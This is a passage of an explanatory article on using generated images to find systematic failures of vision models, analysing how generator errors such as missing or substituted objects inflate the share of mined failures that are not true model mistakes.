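# When Generated Images Mislead the Search for Vision Model Failures

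## How are generated images used to find a vision model's failures?

A vision model is a computer program that takes an image and returns information about it, such as the name of the object it shows. Vision models sort photograph collections, analyze medical scans and help steer cars. A model with high average accuracy can still fail regularly on one kind of image. In a well-known example, classifiers tend to miss cows on beaches because the cows in their training photographs mostly stood on grass. Researchers call this a systematic failure, and they want to find such failures before a model goes into use.

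In recent years, researchers have begun to generate test images instead of collecting them. A text-to-image model, which turns a written description into a picture, generates an image from the words "a photograph of a fly". The vision model then names what is in the picture, and any answer other than "fly" counts as a failure. Nobody has to take or label a photograph, and the test can run over millions of images. However, the picture may not show a fly, in which case the test can count a correct answer as a failure.

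### The models involved

An image classifier scores every label on a fixed list and outputs the one with the highest score, so it gives a label even when none fits. Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that a classifier of animal pictures will name an animal even when the picture shows a car. Many of the classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels, some as narrow as "Persian cat" or "chainlink fence".

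A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and usually answers in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides such a model into three parts: a visual encoder that turns the image into a sequence of vectors, a language model that produces the words, and a mechanism that lets the language model use those vectors. A user can ask the model whether the picture contains a knife, so a failure is a wrong answer to a question, which need not be a wrong label.

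Most current text-to-image models are diffusion models. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture in small steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to predict what to remove. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. An encoder converts the prompt into vectors, which the network receives at every step (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026). The same prompt with different starting noise gives a different picture, so a single sentence can supply thousands of test images. The network has learned which pictures tend to go with which captions, and its pictures usually match the prompt, but nothing in this procedure compares the finished picture with the prompt.

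The *generator* is the text-to-image or image-editing model that produces the test images, and the *tested model* is the classifier, detector or vision-language model whose failures researchers are looking for. The *intended label* is the answer that the prompt or source image implies. A *mined failure* is a generated image that no one has checked yet and on which the tested model's answer differs from the intended label.

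### From a fly to a fly on a flower

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) built a complete search of this kind in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*. They generated images with Imagen, a diffusion model from Google, and mainly tested a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet. One of the labels they drew at random was "fly".

The search begins with a plain prompt, "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The word in brackets comes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree of categories, and helps clarify which meaning of "fly" is intended. The words "realistic photograph" are meant to exclude drawings. Imagen generates many images from this prompt, and the classifier labels each one. Wiles and colleagues were interested only in gross mistakes, so they counted an image as a failure only if the classifier's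 three highest-scoring labels included neither "fly" nor a close relative of it in WordNet. The classifier failed on 0.48% of the images from this prompt. It mistook a fly for a bee in 0.0014% of cases, or about one image in 70,000.

The next step is to describe the failures in words. The pipeline can first group them by wrong label and visual similarity, so that one description fits a whole group. For flies, the researchers chose the wrong label "bee" by hand. A captioning model, Flamingo, then writes a description in short sentences, following three examples written by the researchers. For the flies, it added that the background was blurred and green, that the fly was in focus, and that it sat on a yellow flower. Flamingo could only continue the original prompt, so the caption always contains the word "fly". This keeps the search on its subject, but the caption will still say "fly" even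 if the image shows a different insect.

Imagen then generates new images using the caption as a prompt, the classifier labels them, and the researchers compare the new failure rate with the old one. If the rate has gone up, they try to shorten the caption by testing each sentence separately with the plain prompt and then dropping adjectives. For the fly, this left "it is on a flower". With those words in the prompt, the overall failure rate rose from 0.48% to 4.11%, and the rate at which flies were labeled as bees rose from 0.0014% to 0.72%, a factor of 497.

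To estimate each bee rate, Wiles and colleagues generated images until the classifier had mistaken 20 flies for bees, which took about 1.4 million images with the plain prompt and 2,800 with the flower prompt. A rate based on 20 cases can easily be off by a fifth or more, but this hardly matters when the two rates differ by a factor of about 500. They also ran the comparison ten more times with smaller samples and a stricter rule that counted only the classifier's top label. In those runs, the classifier labeled an average of 0.58% of the flies on flowers as bees, and the rate for plain flies rounded to zero.

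### What the comparison measures

The researchers state their criterion as an inequality. Let $y$ be the intended label, $z$ a description, $x$ an image and $f(x)$ the tested model's answer. Then $p(x \mid y)$ is the distribution of images with label $y$, and $p(x \mid z, y)$ is the distribution of those that also fit the description. The description $z$ is a failure description if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid z, y)}[f(x) \neq y] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid y)}[f(x) \neq y].$$

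The square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so each side is an error rate. For a particular wrong label $\bar{y}$, such as "bee", the statement becomes $f(x) = \bar{y}$.

Nobody can sample from all the images of flies on flowers, or of flies in general, that the classifier might be given. Wiles and colleagues therefore replace these two distributions with Imagen's approximations, $\hat{p}(x \mid z, y)$ and $\hat{p}(x \mid y)$, so in practice "flies on flowers" means whatever Imagen produces from those words.

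The approximation is loose. The same classifier fails on 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test photographs but on only 0.48% of the flies Imagen generates from a plain prompt, and Wiles and colleagues suspect that Imagen produces rather typical, easy examples. The absolute rates are therefore a poor guide to how often the classifier would fail in use. The comparison between two prompts is more reliable, because a fault that affects both sets of images equally will not create a gap between them. However, a fault introduced by the extra words in one prompt can still create a gap.

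### Why researchers do not simply use photographs

Researchers use generated images mainly because the photographs they need are scarce. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) argue in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* that classifiers are most likely to fail on kinds of images that were rare in training, and that test photographs of these kinds are also hard to find. The photographs that do exist are usually not labeled as belonging to the rare kind. Their method, PromptAttack, specifies the object and its circumstances in the prompt, and it found kinds of minivan images that particular classifiers mistake for snowplows, pickups or police vans. Five attributes with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations, so PromptAttack can test a smaller selection in which every combination of values for, say, two attributes occurs at least once.

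Generated images can show scenes that are rarely photographed. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models use the image or rely on common associations. A photograph of a yellow banana can't distinguish between the two, because a model could answer "yellow" either way. The researchers therefore had a language model invent scenes that defy common sense, such as a black banana or a cat towering over city buildings, and write questions and answers about them. An image generator then produced the pictures.

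Generated images are also meant to give researchers control over what changes in a test. Testing whether a beach background confuses a dog classifier requires images of the same sort of dogs as before against a different background. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of getting such images. Taking new photographs gives the most control, but it is slow and expensive, and for polar bears it may be impossible. A web search is quick but finds only existing photographs, and the results for unusual requests often lack either the object or the requested change. A generator can attempt any combination, but it may also change other things. When prompted for plates with utensils, Stable Diffusion produced almost only empty plates, whereas ImageNet's plates usually have food on them.

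Generated images also need labels. Software testers call the difficulty of determining the right answer for a new input the *oracle problem*. With generated images, the prompt provides the label. Metzen and colleagues explicitly assume that an image generated for a given class belongs unambiguously to that class, but they concede that generators sometimes violate this assumption. To limit the damage, they score each kind of image by its median result, which a few bad images cannot shift much.

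Other tools take the answer key from an existing image, though that key can be wrong for the new version. GHOST, a method by Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), can start from a photograph without a knife, for example, and produce a similar picture in which a vision-language model reports one. The right answer is still "no" unless the new picture actually contains a knife, so the researchers use an object detector to discard images that do. *VLTest* (2026) likewise filters out variants that are likely to change the expected answer before testing the model.

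### Whose mistake is a mismatch?

Riccio and Tonella provide the terms for judging a mined failure. A *valid image* is one that a person can confidently label using the task's set of labels. It need not look real, since a digitally altered dog can be unconvincing as a photograph and still be plainly a dog. A *label-preserving image* is a valid image that people give the intended label. If the prompt is for a fly and the image clearly shows a bee, the image is valid because "bee" is on ImageNet's list of labels, but it is not label-preserving. A brown smear on a petal is not valid. A *true failure* is a mined failure whose image is valid and label-preserving, so the mistake is the tested model's.

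Both properties need checking, and *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used human assessors to do this because the available automatic validators only test whether an image resembles the training data, not whether its label has changed.

An image that does not match its intended label is a *generator error*. Images that do match can still mislead. They may contain *artifacts*, which are visible or invisible traces of the generation process that a camera would not produce, or show *distribution drift*, a systematic difference from real photographs of the same subject in style, composition or how often attributes appear. The evidence that a failure matters outside the generator is *recurrence on real photographs*, which means that the model makes the same kind of mistake at a raised rate on real photographs that fit the same description.

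If $h(x)$ is the label that people give to image $x$, with no label for an invalid image, the rate that the pipeline measures splits into two parts:

$$\hat{P}(f(x) \neq y) = \hat{P}(f(x) \neq y,\; h(x) = y) + \hat{P}(f(x) \neq y,\; h(x) \neq y).$$

Only the first part consists of true failures. The pipeline records the sum.

For the fly, the 0.72% comes from 20 of about 2,800 images. If Imagen had drawn a bee instead of a fly in those 20, a flawless classifier would have produced the same figure. This is plausible because generators are trained on captioned pictures from the web, where an insect on a flower is often a bee. Wiles and colleagues repeated the test with two other generators, using 30 images per prompt. With DALL·E 2, adding the flower to the prompt raised the number of images classified as bees from zero to nine. With Stable Diffusion, failures rose only from one to two. The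 DALL·E 2 result makes it less likely that the problem is specific to Imagen, but a second generator trained on similar pictures could also draw bees in place of flies.

Their results for other classifiers are a better clue. The vision transformer ViT-B/8, a stronger classifier, made the bee mistake on only 0.0027% of Imagen's pictures of flies on flowers. If 0.72% of the pictures had shown unmistakable bees, a good classifier should have labeled most of those as bees too. This inference isn't conclusive, because the counting rule ignores any image for which "fly" is among the top three labels, so a picture of a bee might go uncounted. Still, the results suggest that most of the 20 images showed flies and that the ResNet-50 misclassified them.

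Few mined failures come with such a cross-check, and generator errors are common enough to matter. Wiles and colleagues inspected 2,000 Imagen pictures across 200 labels and found that 1.45% showed an object from the wrong WordNet family, about three times the classifier's failure rate on plain flies. So when the tested model's answer doesn't match the prompt, either the model or the generator may be wrong.

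## In what ways can the generated image be at fault?

A generated image can have the wrong content, for example by leaving out the object named in the prompt. Artifacts and distribution drift are a different kind of fault, because an image can have either and still show the right content.

### Errors of content

The most obvious error is a missing object. Wiles and colleagues asked Imagen for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side and got a lemon with no visible saltshaker. This probably happens because no rule reserves a region of the image for each noun in the prompt. At every denoising step, each region receives a weighted mixture of the vectors that represent the words, so a word with a strong visual association can dominate the image while another has almost no effect. If a classifier labels this image "lemon", the test counts a failure even though the label is correct.

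The generator sometimes draws a similar object instead of the one named in the prompt. Given a prompt for an ocarina, a small wind instrument, Imagen sometimes drew a maraca, which is a rattle. Few captions mention ocarinas, so the generator may have learned little more than that the word refers to a small musical instrument. This error is hard to spot in the test results because "maraca" is also an ImageNet label, so a classifier that correctly names the maraca appears to have confused two similar instruments.

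The prompt may be ambiguous. A "walking stick" can be a cane or an insect, and ImageNet's label means the insect. The WordNet category in brackets was meant to settle such cases, but it doesn't always help. For ImageNet's lighthouse label, the prompt asked for "a beacon (structure)". A lamp on a steel mast would fit that prompt, and not labeling it a lighthouse would hardly be a classifier error.

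The other errors concern details. In *GenEval 2* (2025), which presents a test set for generators, Kamath, Chang and colleagues point out that a user needs "a brown dog and a black cat" to give a different picture from "a black dog and a brown cat". A generator can swap the colors because both colors and both animals are available to every region of the image. Counts go wrong because the network refines all regions at once without keeping count of the objects. Relations go wrong when the prompt asks for an unusual arrangement and the generator produces the usual one. Negations fail because captions describe what is in a picture and seldom what is absent, so the words "no flowers" may well produce flowers.

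When the prompt asks for a fly on a flower and the image lacks the fly, a correct answer counts as a failure. If the image lacks only the flower, the label is still correct, but the image doesn't test the model on flies on flowers. Enough such images can lower the measured failure rate and hide a real weakness. When the tested model answers questions about images, the intended label can be a detail such as a count or color, and an image that gets it wrong also produces a false failure.

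Tools that edit an existing photograph can fail in two further ways. They may return the photograph unchanged, so that nothing new is tested, or they may ignore it and draw a new picture, which the old label may not fit. *ImagenWorld* (Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026), a large human evaluation of 14 image generators and editors, found that the rate of the second error depends heavily on the editor. OmniGen2 and Step1X-Edit drew an entirely new image in about 17% of editing tasks and Flux.1 Kontext in 14.4%, compared with 3.4% for InstructPix2Pix and 0.6% for IC-Edit. An editor that rarely replaces the photograph may still follow instructions poorly. InstructPix2Pix received the lowest human rating for following instructions.

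### Concepts that a generator cannot draw

Content errors cluster on particular prompts, so testers cannot treat them as noise. When Wiles and colleagues audited Imagen on 200 labels, it systematically misdrew only one, the porcupine. Someone testing porcupines therefore cannot rely on a low average error rate. The clustering also limits PromptAttack's safeguard, the median score, which fails when most images of one kind are bad.

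In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that generators fail to draw, without choosing the concepts in advance. They took 10,000 pairs of images and captions from LAION-5B, a web collection used to train many generators, and had four generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky) draw a new image from each caption. If a concept is common in the original images but rare in the new ones, the generator may be unable to draw it.

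To count concepts, the researchers needed a way to read them off an image. DINOv2, a vision model that learned from images without labels, first turns each image into vectors. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on top of it, then rewrites each vector as a sum of at most five entries from a dictionary of 32,000. Ideally, each entry corresponds to one thing that a person could name, such as a palm tree, and its weight in the sum, the activation, indicates how strongly that thing is present. For each concept $k$, with activation $\xi_k$, the researchers compared the average over generated images $x'$ with the average over real images $x$:

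$$\delta(k) = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[\xi_k(x')] - \mathbb{E}[\xi_k(x)]\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no difference. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept a *suppressed blindspot* if $\delta(k)$ is below 0.1 and an *exaggerated blindspot* if it is above 0.9.

The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, while wood-grain backgrounds and palm trees appeared too often. All four generators leaned toward suppression. Concepts that were rare in the real images tended to show larger discrepancies. This is a problem for failure discovery, because researchers use generators to obtain images of rare things.

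Generators from the same family shared many of their blindspots. Across all concepts, the $\delta$ values of Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at 0.82 with those of version 2.1, but only at 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. Repeating a test with a second generator therefore does more to rule out generator errors when that generator comes from a different family.

A low $\delta$ can result from a vague caption rather than a generator's inability to draw something. Web captions are often vague, and no generator can be expected to include a bird feeder that the caption doesn't mention. The researchers therefore also tested two concepts directly. ChatGPT-4o wrote 50 prompts for each, the generators drew five images per prompt, and the researchers looked through all of them. Kandinsky drew the occasional holder or string but generally no complete bird feeder, whereas Stable Diffusion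 1.5 could draw one. Kandinsky could also draw glossy DVD discs, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 managed little more than a round hole. These results confirm that blindspots exist and differ between generators, but two concepts are too few to establish how many of the low $\delta$ values reflect a real inability. All four generators are also now several years old.

### How often do current generators miss the prompt?

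Image generators have become much better at following simple prompts. Kamath and colleagues tested eight of them on the 553 prompts of GenEval, the 2023 predecessor of their own test set. These prompts ask for one or two everyday objects, sometimes with a color, a position or a count between two and four. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the majority decided. Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in 2022, got 42.5% of the images right, and its successor SDXL got 56.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2025, reached 93.1%, and longer, rewritten versions of the prompts raised this to 96.7%.

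Generators are less accurate when prompts combine more details. *GenEval 2* has prompts with three to ten details each, such as seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. Human judges found that the best generator got everything right for only 35.8% of the prompts. Spatial relations, counts and verbs that link two animals, such as "chasing", were the hardest to get right. Part of the drop in accuracy comes simply from the number of details. If a generator gets each detail right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all $n$ right with probability $p^n$, which is only 32% for $p = 0.85$ and $n = 7$. A generator is therefore more likely to get a long failure description wrong than a short one, even if it handles each part fairly well.

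Sani and colleagues had three people rate each image on a five-point scale, then converted the ratings to a range from 0 to 1. For images made from text alone, GPT-Image-1 averaged 0.90 on following the prompt, Qwen-Image 0.82 and SDXL 0.55. An average of 0.90 does not mean that 90% of the images were correct, and the averages cover screenshots and charts as well as photographs. Still, the ratings show that an image's visual appeal is a poor guide to whether it follows the prompt. SDXL scored 0.70 for visual appeal and Qwen-Image 0.92, both well above their scores for following the prompt. The gap was often wider in editing tasks. Flux.1 Kontext, for example, scored 0.76 for appeal and 0.52 for following the instruction.

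The newest generators still fail often on prompts designed to be hard. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) wrote 801 such prompts for *GenOlympiad*, including one for a compass whose needle points toward the setting sun. The table shows the percentage of scored images that met every hard requirement for two leading commercial generators and FLUX.2 dev, whose weights are public.

| Type of demand | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | FLUX.2 dev |
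|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large numbers and exact measures | 17.1 | 13.2 | 1.4 |
| Spatial and 3D relations | 11.2 | 18.4 | 5.6 |
| Scenes contrary to common sense | 27.8 | 23.0 | 3.6 |
| Physical consistency | 13.1 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| Legible, correct text | 41.5 | 30.4 | 1.4 |
| World knowledge | 10.5 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| All nine types | 23.9 | 14.9 | 3.5 |

The row on scenes contrary to common sense is directly relevant to tests like that of Lin and colleagues, which uses prompts such as black bananas and giant cats. These prompts are much easier than a football team celebrating because it finished last, but they require the same kind of departure from the training pictures.

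These percentages depend on the prompts as well as the generator. *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested generators on 600 prompts with 27 finer types of requirement, and found that the leading models did well on world knowledge and struggled most with logical relations such as cause and contrast. In *GenOlympiad*, however, world knowledge is the weakest of the nine areas for Nano Banana Pro and the second weakest for GPT-Image-2.5. The results probably differ because the two sets of prompts require very different kinds of knowledge, since *GenOlympiad* includes questions about current air quality and time differences between countries. To know the error rate for a particular failure description, a tester has to measure it on images made from that description.

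Rewriting the prompts can also help. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote them, GPT-Image-2.5's overall score rose from 14.9 to 33.0, mostly through gains in text and in tasks that require a calculation before drawing. Spatial relations barely improved. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote code to draw the scene, scored higher, at 40.5, but Hu and colleagues found its images less visually pleasing. Images drawn with code are also of limited use for testing a classifier of photographs.

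### One disagreement, two readings

Software computes the scores in *GenOlympiad*, and it can misread an image just as a tested model can. The original GenEval has the same weakness because it checks each generated image with an object detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. If the prompt includes "a dining table" and the detector finds none, GenEval counts an error by the generator. Failure discovery also uses a prompt, a generator and a recognition model, but it counts the disagreement as an error by the recognition model.

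Kamath and colleagues give an example that fits both readings. The dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, surrounded by chairs or people. The detector recognized a table drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1, but in an image of a table by the newer generator Bagel, the detector found a bench and no dining table. GenEval marked Bagel wrong. A researcher looking for detector failures would have correctly recorded the same result as a weakness on unusual views of tables.

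When a classifier's answer disagrees with the prompt, the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the classifier or the image generator made the mistake. In one example from Wiles and colleagues, a ResNet-50 answered "Maltese dog" for 4.59% of the images generated from a plain prompt for a feather boa (a fluffy scarf). When the prompt described the boa as white and fluffy, the figure rose to 41.67%. They list this among the classifier's hallucinations, but the added words also describe a Maltese dog, and the generator might have drawn one.

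| | Classifier answers "feather boa" | Classifier answers "Maltese dog" |
|---|---|---|
| **Image shows a feather boa** | Both models are right | The classifier is wrong: a true failure |
| **Image shows a Maltese dog** | Both models are wrong, and the test records a success | The generator is wrong, and the classifier is right |

An automatic test can show which column an image falls into, but not which row. The 41.67% is the total of the right-hand column, and it would be the same however the images were split between that column's two cells. The left-hand column has a similar problem, because two errors can cancel out and look like a success.

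To find which row a case belongs in, someone has to examine the image independently of the tested model. Human judges did this for GenEval. The detector rejected 24.6% of the images by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, while people rejected only 6.9%. At least seven in ten of the detector's rejections were therefore mistakes, even if it rejected every image that people did. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the detector's overall score was within about two percentage points of the human score. Kamath and colleagues call this growing gap *benchmark drift*. The detector stayed the same while generators began to produce images unlike those it could handle.

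Another model can also examine the image. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making generators follow complex prompts, includes an audit of 227 images that the GenEval detector had marked wrong. GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them (83.7%) satisfied the prompt. The share was lower for prompts about color, at 29 of 41. This agrees well with the human results, but a second model adds less evidence if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. *DynEval* (2026) reports that EvalMuse, an automatic judge trained on 40,000 human ratings, has difficulty with negation and counting, which generators also get wrong. A judge may accept a faulty image or reject a good one on such prompts.

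Hu and colleagues deal with this uncertainty by leaving some images out. Their software marks the relevant objects, checks the marks and tries again if they are wrong. If it still cannot locate the objects, the task receives no score. This avoids counting the judge's visual mistakes as generator errors, but it can also exclude real errors, because the software may fail to find an object that the generator drew badly.

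Replacing one of the models provides weaker evidence. After finding that their classifier mistook crayfish in nets for chainlink fences, Wiles and colleagues repeated the test with DALL·E 2. The classifier labeled none of 30 images "chainlink fence" without the net and four with it, so a quirk of Imagen alone cannot explain the error. But a swap can also mislead. In the dining table case, the detector was wrong, even though the disagreement appeared when Bagel replaced Stable Diffusion 2.1. The older generator had never drawn the kind of table that exposed the detector's error. A swap shows which conditions produce the disagreement, but someone still has to look at the image to determine which model is wrong.

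### Testing without images

In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) tested classifiers on sentences instead of images, because sentences are much easier to produce than test images for every situation a classifier might meet. They used CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors in a shared space, with matching images and captions close together. They trained a classifier on image vectors and then fed it the vectors of sentences such as "a photo of a gull on the ocean". If the classifier calls landbirds waterbirds whenever the sentence mentions the ocean, it has probably learned to rely on the background. This method avoids the content errors that image generators make, since a sentence about a saltshaker always includes the saltshaker.

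The substitution works only if the classifier treats text vectors like image vectors, although the two kinds occupy separate parts of the space. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between them is roughly a constant vector $g$, so $x \approx y + g$ for an image vector $x$ and its caption's vector $y$. They also found that $g$ is at right angles to the directions in which images differ from one another, so a linear classifier that uses only those directions gives the same answer with or without $g$. The approximation is better for averages than for individual images. On COCO, the cosine similarity with the average gap was 0.94 for the gap of a whole class, but 0.70 for the gap of a single image-caption pair.

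Avoiding images limits the method to classifiers built on a shared space like CLIP's, so it cannot test the ResNet-50 that Wiles and colleagues examined, which takes only pixels. It also cannot reveal mistakes that depend on visual details no sentence conveys.

That drawback was easier to justify when generators were worse. In GenEval's human evaluation, Stable Diffusion 2.1 got fewer than half of the prompts right, even though they were simple. Later generators are dependable for one or two everyday objects, but not for scenes with many details, exact counts or unusual relations. How accurate the generator needs to be also depends on how often the tested model fails. If a generator gets 3% of its images wrong, most of a measured 40% failure rate must be true failures, but a measured 1% rate could be entirely generator errors.

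## Why are generator errors more common among mined failures than among all generated images?

Suppose a generator produces 10,000 images and 9,600 of them are label-preserving. The tested model gets 1% of those wrong, which gives 96 true failures. The other 400 images show something else, and the model disagrees with the prompt on 90% of them, mostly because it correctly names what they show. That adds 360 mined failures, for a total of 456. Generator errors are then 4% of all images but 79% of the mined failures.

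The search keeps images for which the vision model's prediction differs from the prompt. This happens far more often when the image doesn't match its prompt than when it does. Generator errors can therefore account for most of the mined failures, even if the generator rarely makes mistakes.

### The share of true failures

Let $q$ be the share of generated images that are label-preserving, $e$ the tested model's error rate on those images, and $d$ the chance that its answer differs from the intended label on the rest. The observed failure rate $F$ and the share of true failures among mined failures $T$ are

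$$F = qe + (1-q)d, \qquad T = \frac{qe}{F}.$$

With $q = 0.96$ and $d = 0.9$, the two depend on the tested model's error rate as follows.

| Error rate $e$ | Observed failure rate $F$ | Share of true failures $T$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 27.6% | 87% |
| 5% | 8.4% | 57% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 3% |

The better the tested model, the less a mined failure shows. The generator contributes the same 3.6 percentage points in every row, and as the model improves, the true failures shrink around that fixed amount. Written as odds, the relation is

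$$\frac{T}{1-T} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{e}{d},$$

so halving the model's error rate halves the odds that a mined failure is real. To keep $T$ at 87% for a model with a 1% error rate, the generator could afford only about one wrong image in 600, instead of one in 25.

Generator errors are over-represented among mined failures by a factor of $d/F$. Since $F$ is a weighted average of $e$ and $d$, this factor exceeds 1 whenever $d$ is larger than $e$. This is nearly always true, but a model that fails on almost every correct image of some kind would be an exception.

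$d$ also depends on the tested model. Suppose the generator draws a bee when asked for a fly. An accurate classifier labels the image "bee", which the test counts as a failure. A classifier that confuses the two insects may output "fly" and pass. Accurate models therefore tend to have a higher $d$ and a lower $e$, and both differences reduce $T$. The lenient top-three counting rule lowers both $d$ and $e$.

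### The same effect with wrongly labeled photographs

The argument also applies to photographs, since their labels can be wrong, and researchers have measured the relevant rates for them. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, counted the wrong labels among photographs that classifiers missed in ImageNet's validation set of 50,000, which two separate groups had relabeled. By the newer relabeling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. A single ResNet-50 missed a quarter of the photographs, and 28% of those had a wrong label. All 66 classifiers in the main group missed the same 1,892 photographs, and of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label (69% by the older relabeling).

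Guo's formula $\theta = \pi c/f$ gives the share $\theta$ of wrong labels among the images that the classifiers miss. Here $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $c$ is the share of wrongly labeled images that the classifiers miss, and $f$ is the share of all images that they miss. Substituting $\pi = 1-q$, $c = d$ and $f = F$ gives $\theta = 1-T$.

In Guo's data, a failure shared by more models was less trustworthy, because its label was more likely to be wrong. Each time a stricter rule halved the number of surviving images, the share of wrong labels among them rose by a factor of about 1.4. The counts imply that roughly a fifth of the wrongly labeled photographs counted as failures for all 66 classifiers, compared with under 2% of the correctly labeled ones. Requiring agreement lowers both $d$ and $e$, but it lowers $e$ much faster.

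Wrong labels are most overrepresented among failures when the classifiers are very accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, 0.8% of the test labels differ from the label most people choose. The strictest combinations of Guo's most accurate classifiers left 13 to 36 images, about half of them with wrong labels.

Guo also replayed the selection rule behind ImageNet-D, a benchmark of diffusion-generated images that four models all misclassify. On the validation photographs, this rule kept 10.8% of the images, and 41.4% of those had a wrong label. The replay does not measure the labels of ImageNet-D, because its images are different and its makers added a manual check. Such a check can greatly reduce label errors. For ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers misclassified, people picked out clear pictures of single objects after the failures were selected.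 Among the released images whose labels could be judged, one annotator working for Guo found that 10% were wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), however, estimates that benchmarks derived from ImageNet have error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's own, and selection for failures is one likely reason.

### The audit of Imagen

Wiles and colleagues audited ten generated images for each of 200 labels, which gives an estimate of $q$. Of these images, 3.95% did not show the intended object, including the 1.45% from the wrong WordNet family. The 3.95% figure applies to a search that counts any wrong label as a failure. Their own search does not count confusions within a family, so 1.45% is the fairer comparison for it.

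With plain prompts, the ResNet-50 failed on 0.11% of Persian cat images, 0.48% of fly images and 0.93% of crayfish images, all below 1.45%. If Imagen generated these three animals as unreliably as it generated the average label, generator errors could account for all of these failures.

However, given the same figures, the average cannot hold for all three. Generator errors contribute $(1-q)d$ to the failure rate, which cannot exceed the total. If $d$ is 0.9, at most 0.12% of the Persian cat images can show something from another family, about a twelfth of the average rate. Either Imagen is unusually good at Persian cats, or most of the wrong images do not count as classifier failures.

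Ten images per label are too few to decide between these. A label with no errors in ten images could still have an error rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. The porcupine, the one label that Imagen systematically misdrew, may also distort the average. If Imagen drew all ten porcupines as members of another family, they made up about a third of the 29 images behind the 1.45%, and the rate for the other 199 labels was 0.95%. So $T$ could be close to zero or close to one for flies from the plain prompt.

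Reports on other tools sometimes draw a firmer conclusion from the same kind of audit. *DILLEMA* (2025), which presents a tool for altering photographs, reports that 299 of 300 images kept their labels and infers that failures are often the model's fault, but that inference also requires the model's error rate. Checking the mined failures directly doesn't require that rate, and it can give a very different figure. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two people checked handwritten digits that had changed a classifier's answer, and they accepted only 44% of those the generator had produced without its safeguard.

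### Why comparing two prompts does not remove the problem

Wiles and colleagues base their conclusions on the change in failure rate when they add a phrase, which removes any fault that the two sets of images share. But the added phrase can change $q$ as well as $e$. Write $q_0$ for the plain prompt and $q_1$ for the longer one, and suppose that the phrase has no effect at all on the tested model, so that $e$ and $d$ stay the same. The failure rate still changes by

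$$F_1 - F_0 = (q_0 - q_1)(d - e).$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $d = 0.9$, a drop in $q$ from 0.99 to 0.90 raises the failure rate from 1.9% to 9.9%. The phrase appears to make the model fail about five times as often, although the model's error rate on correct images is still 1%.

The extra length alone makes such a drop plausible, and the search makes it more likely. The search tries many phrases and keeps those that raise the failure rate most, so it tends to select phrases that cause generator errors as well as phrases that cause classifier errors.

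When the search looks for one particular wrong answer, $d$ becomes the chance that a wrong picture receives that answer. The phrase can then raise the rate by changing what the generator draws when it goes wrong, even if $q$ stays constant.

The most extreme entry in the appendix by Wiles and colleagues concerns envelopes. The ResNet-50 labeled 1.04% of the images "ping-pong ball" when the prompt was plain, and 75% when the prompt described the envelope as white with a red dot on it. The classifier has a surprising weakness if nearly all the images from the second prompt showed envelopes, but not if three quarters of them showed a small white ball with a red mark. The reported rate is consistent with either case and with anything in between.

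The same question applies to several other entries. Adding "It is yellow" and a blurred background to a prompt for a balloon raised the rate of "ping-pong ball" from 0.53% to 17.86%. Putting a lighthouse on a small island at the horizon raised the rate of "submarine" from 0.041% to 12.5%, but at that distance the lighthouse may have been too small for anyone to recognize. The classifier labeled a lighter with a flame coming out of it a "candle" in 41.67% of cases, up from 5.37%, but some of those pictures may have contained a candle, or both objects. Wiles and colleagues illustrate these failures with example images, but chosen examples do not show what share of the images were right.

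Statistical significance does not show whether the vision model or the generator made the errors. The repeated runs of the fly and crayfish comparisons gave p-values of 0.00015 and 0.00006, which make chance an unlikely explanation for the higher rates. A generator that reliably draws bees on flowers would produce equally small p-values.

Comparing two classifiers on the same prompt is safer. Both are tested on images with the same $q$, so if $d$ is similar for the two, the generator's contribution cancels, leaving $q$ times the difference in their error rates. This is why the ViT-B/8's much lower rate of "bee" predictions on the flies-on-flowers prompt was evidence against the suspicion that Imagen had drawn bees.

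### Correcting the failure rate with an audited sample

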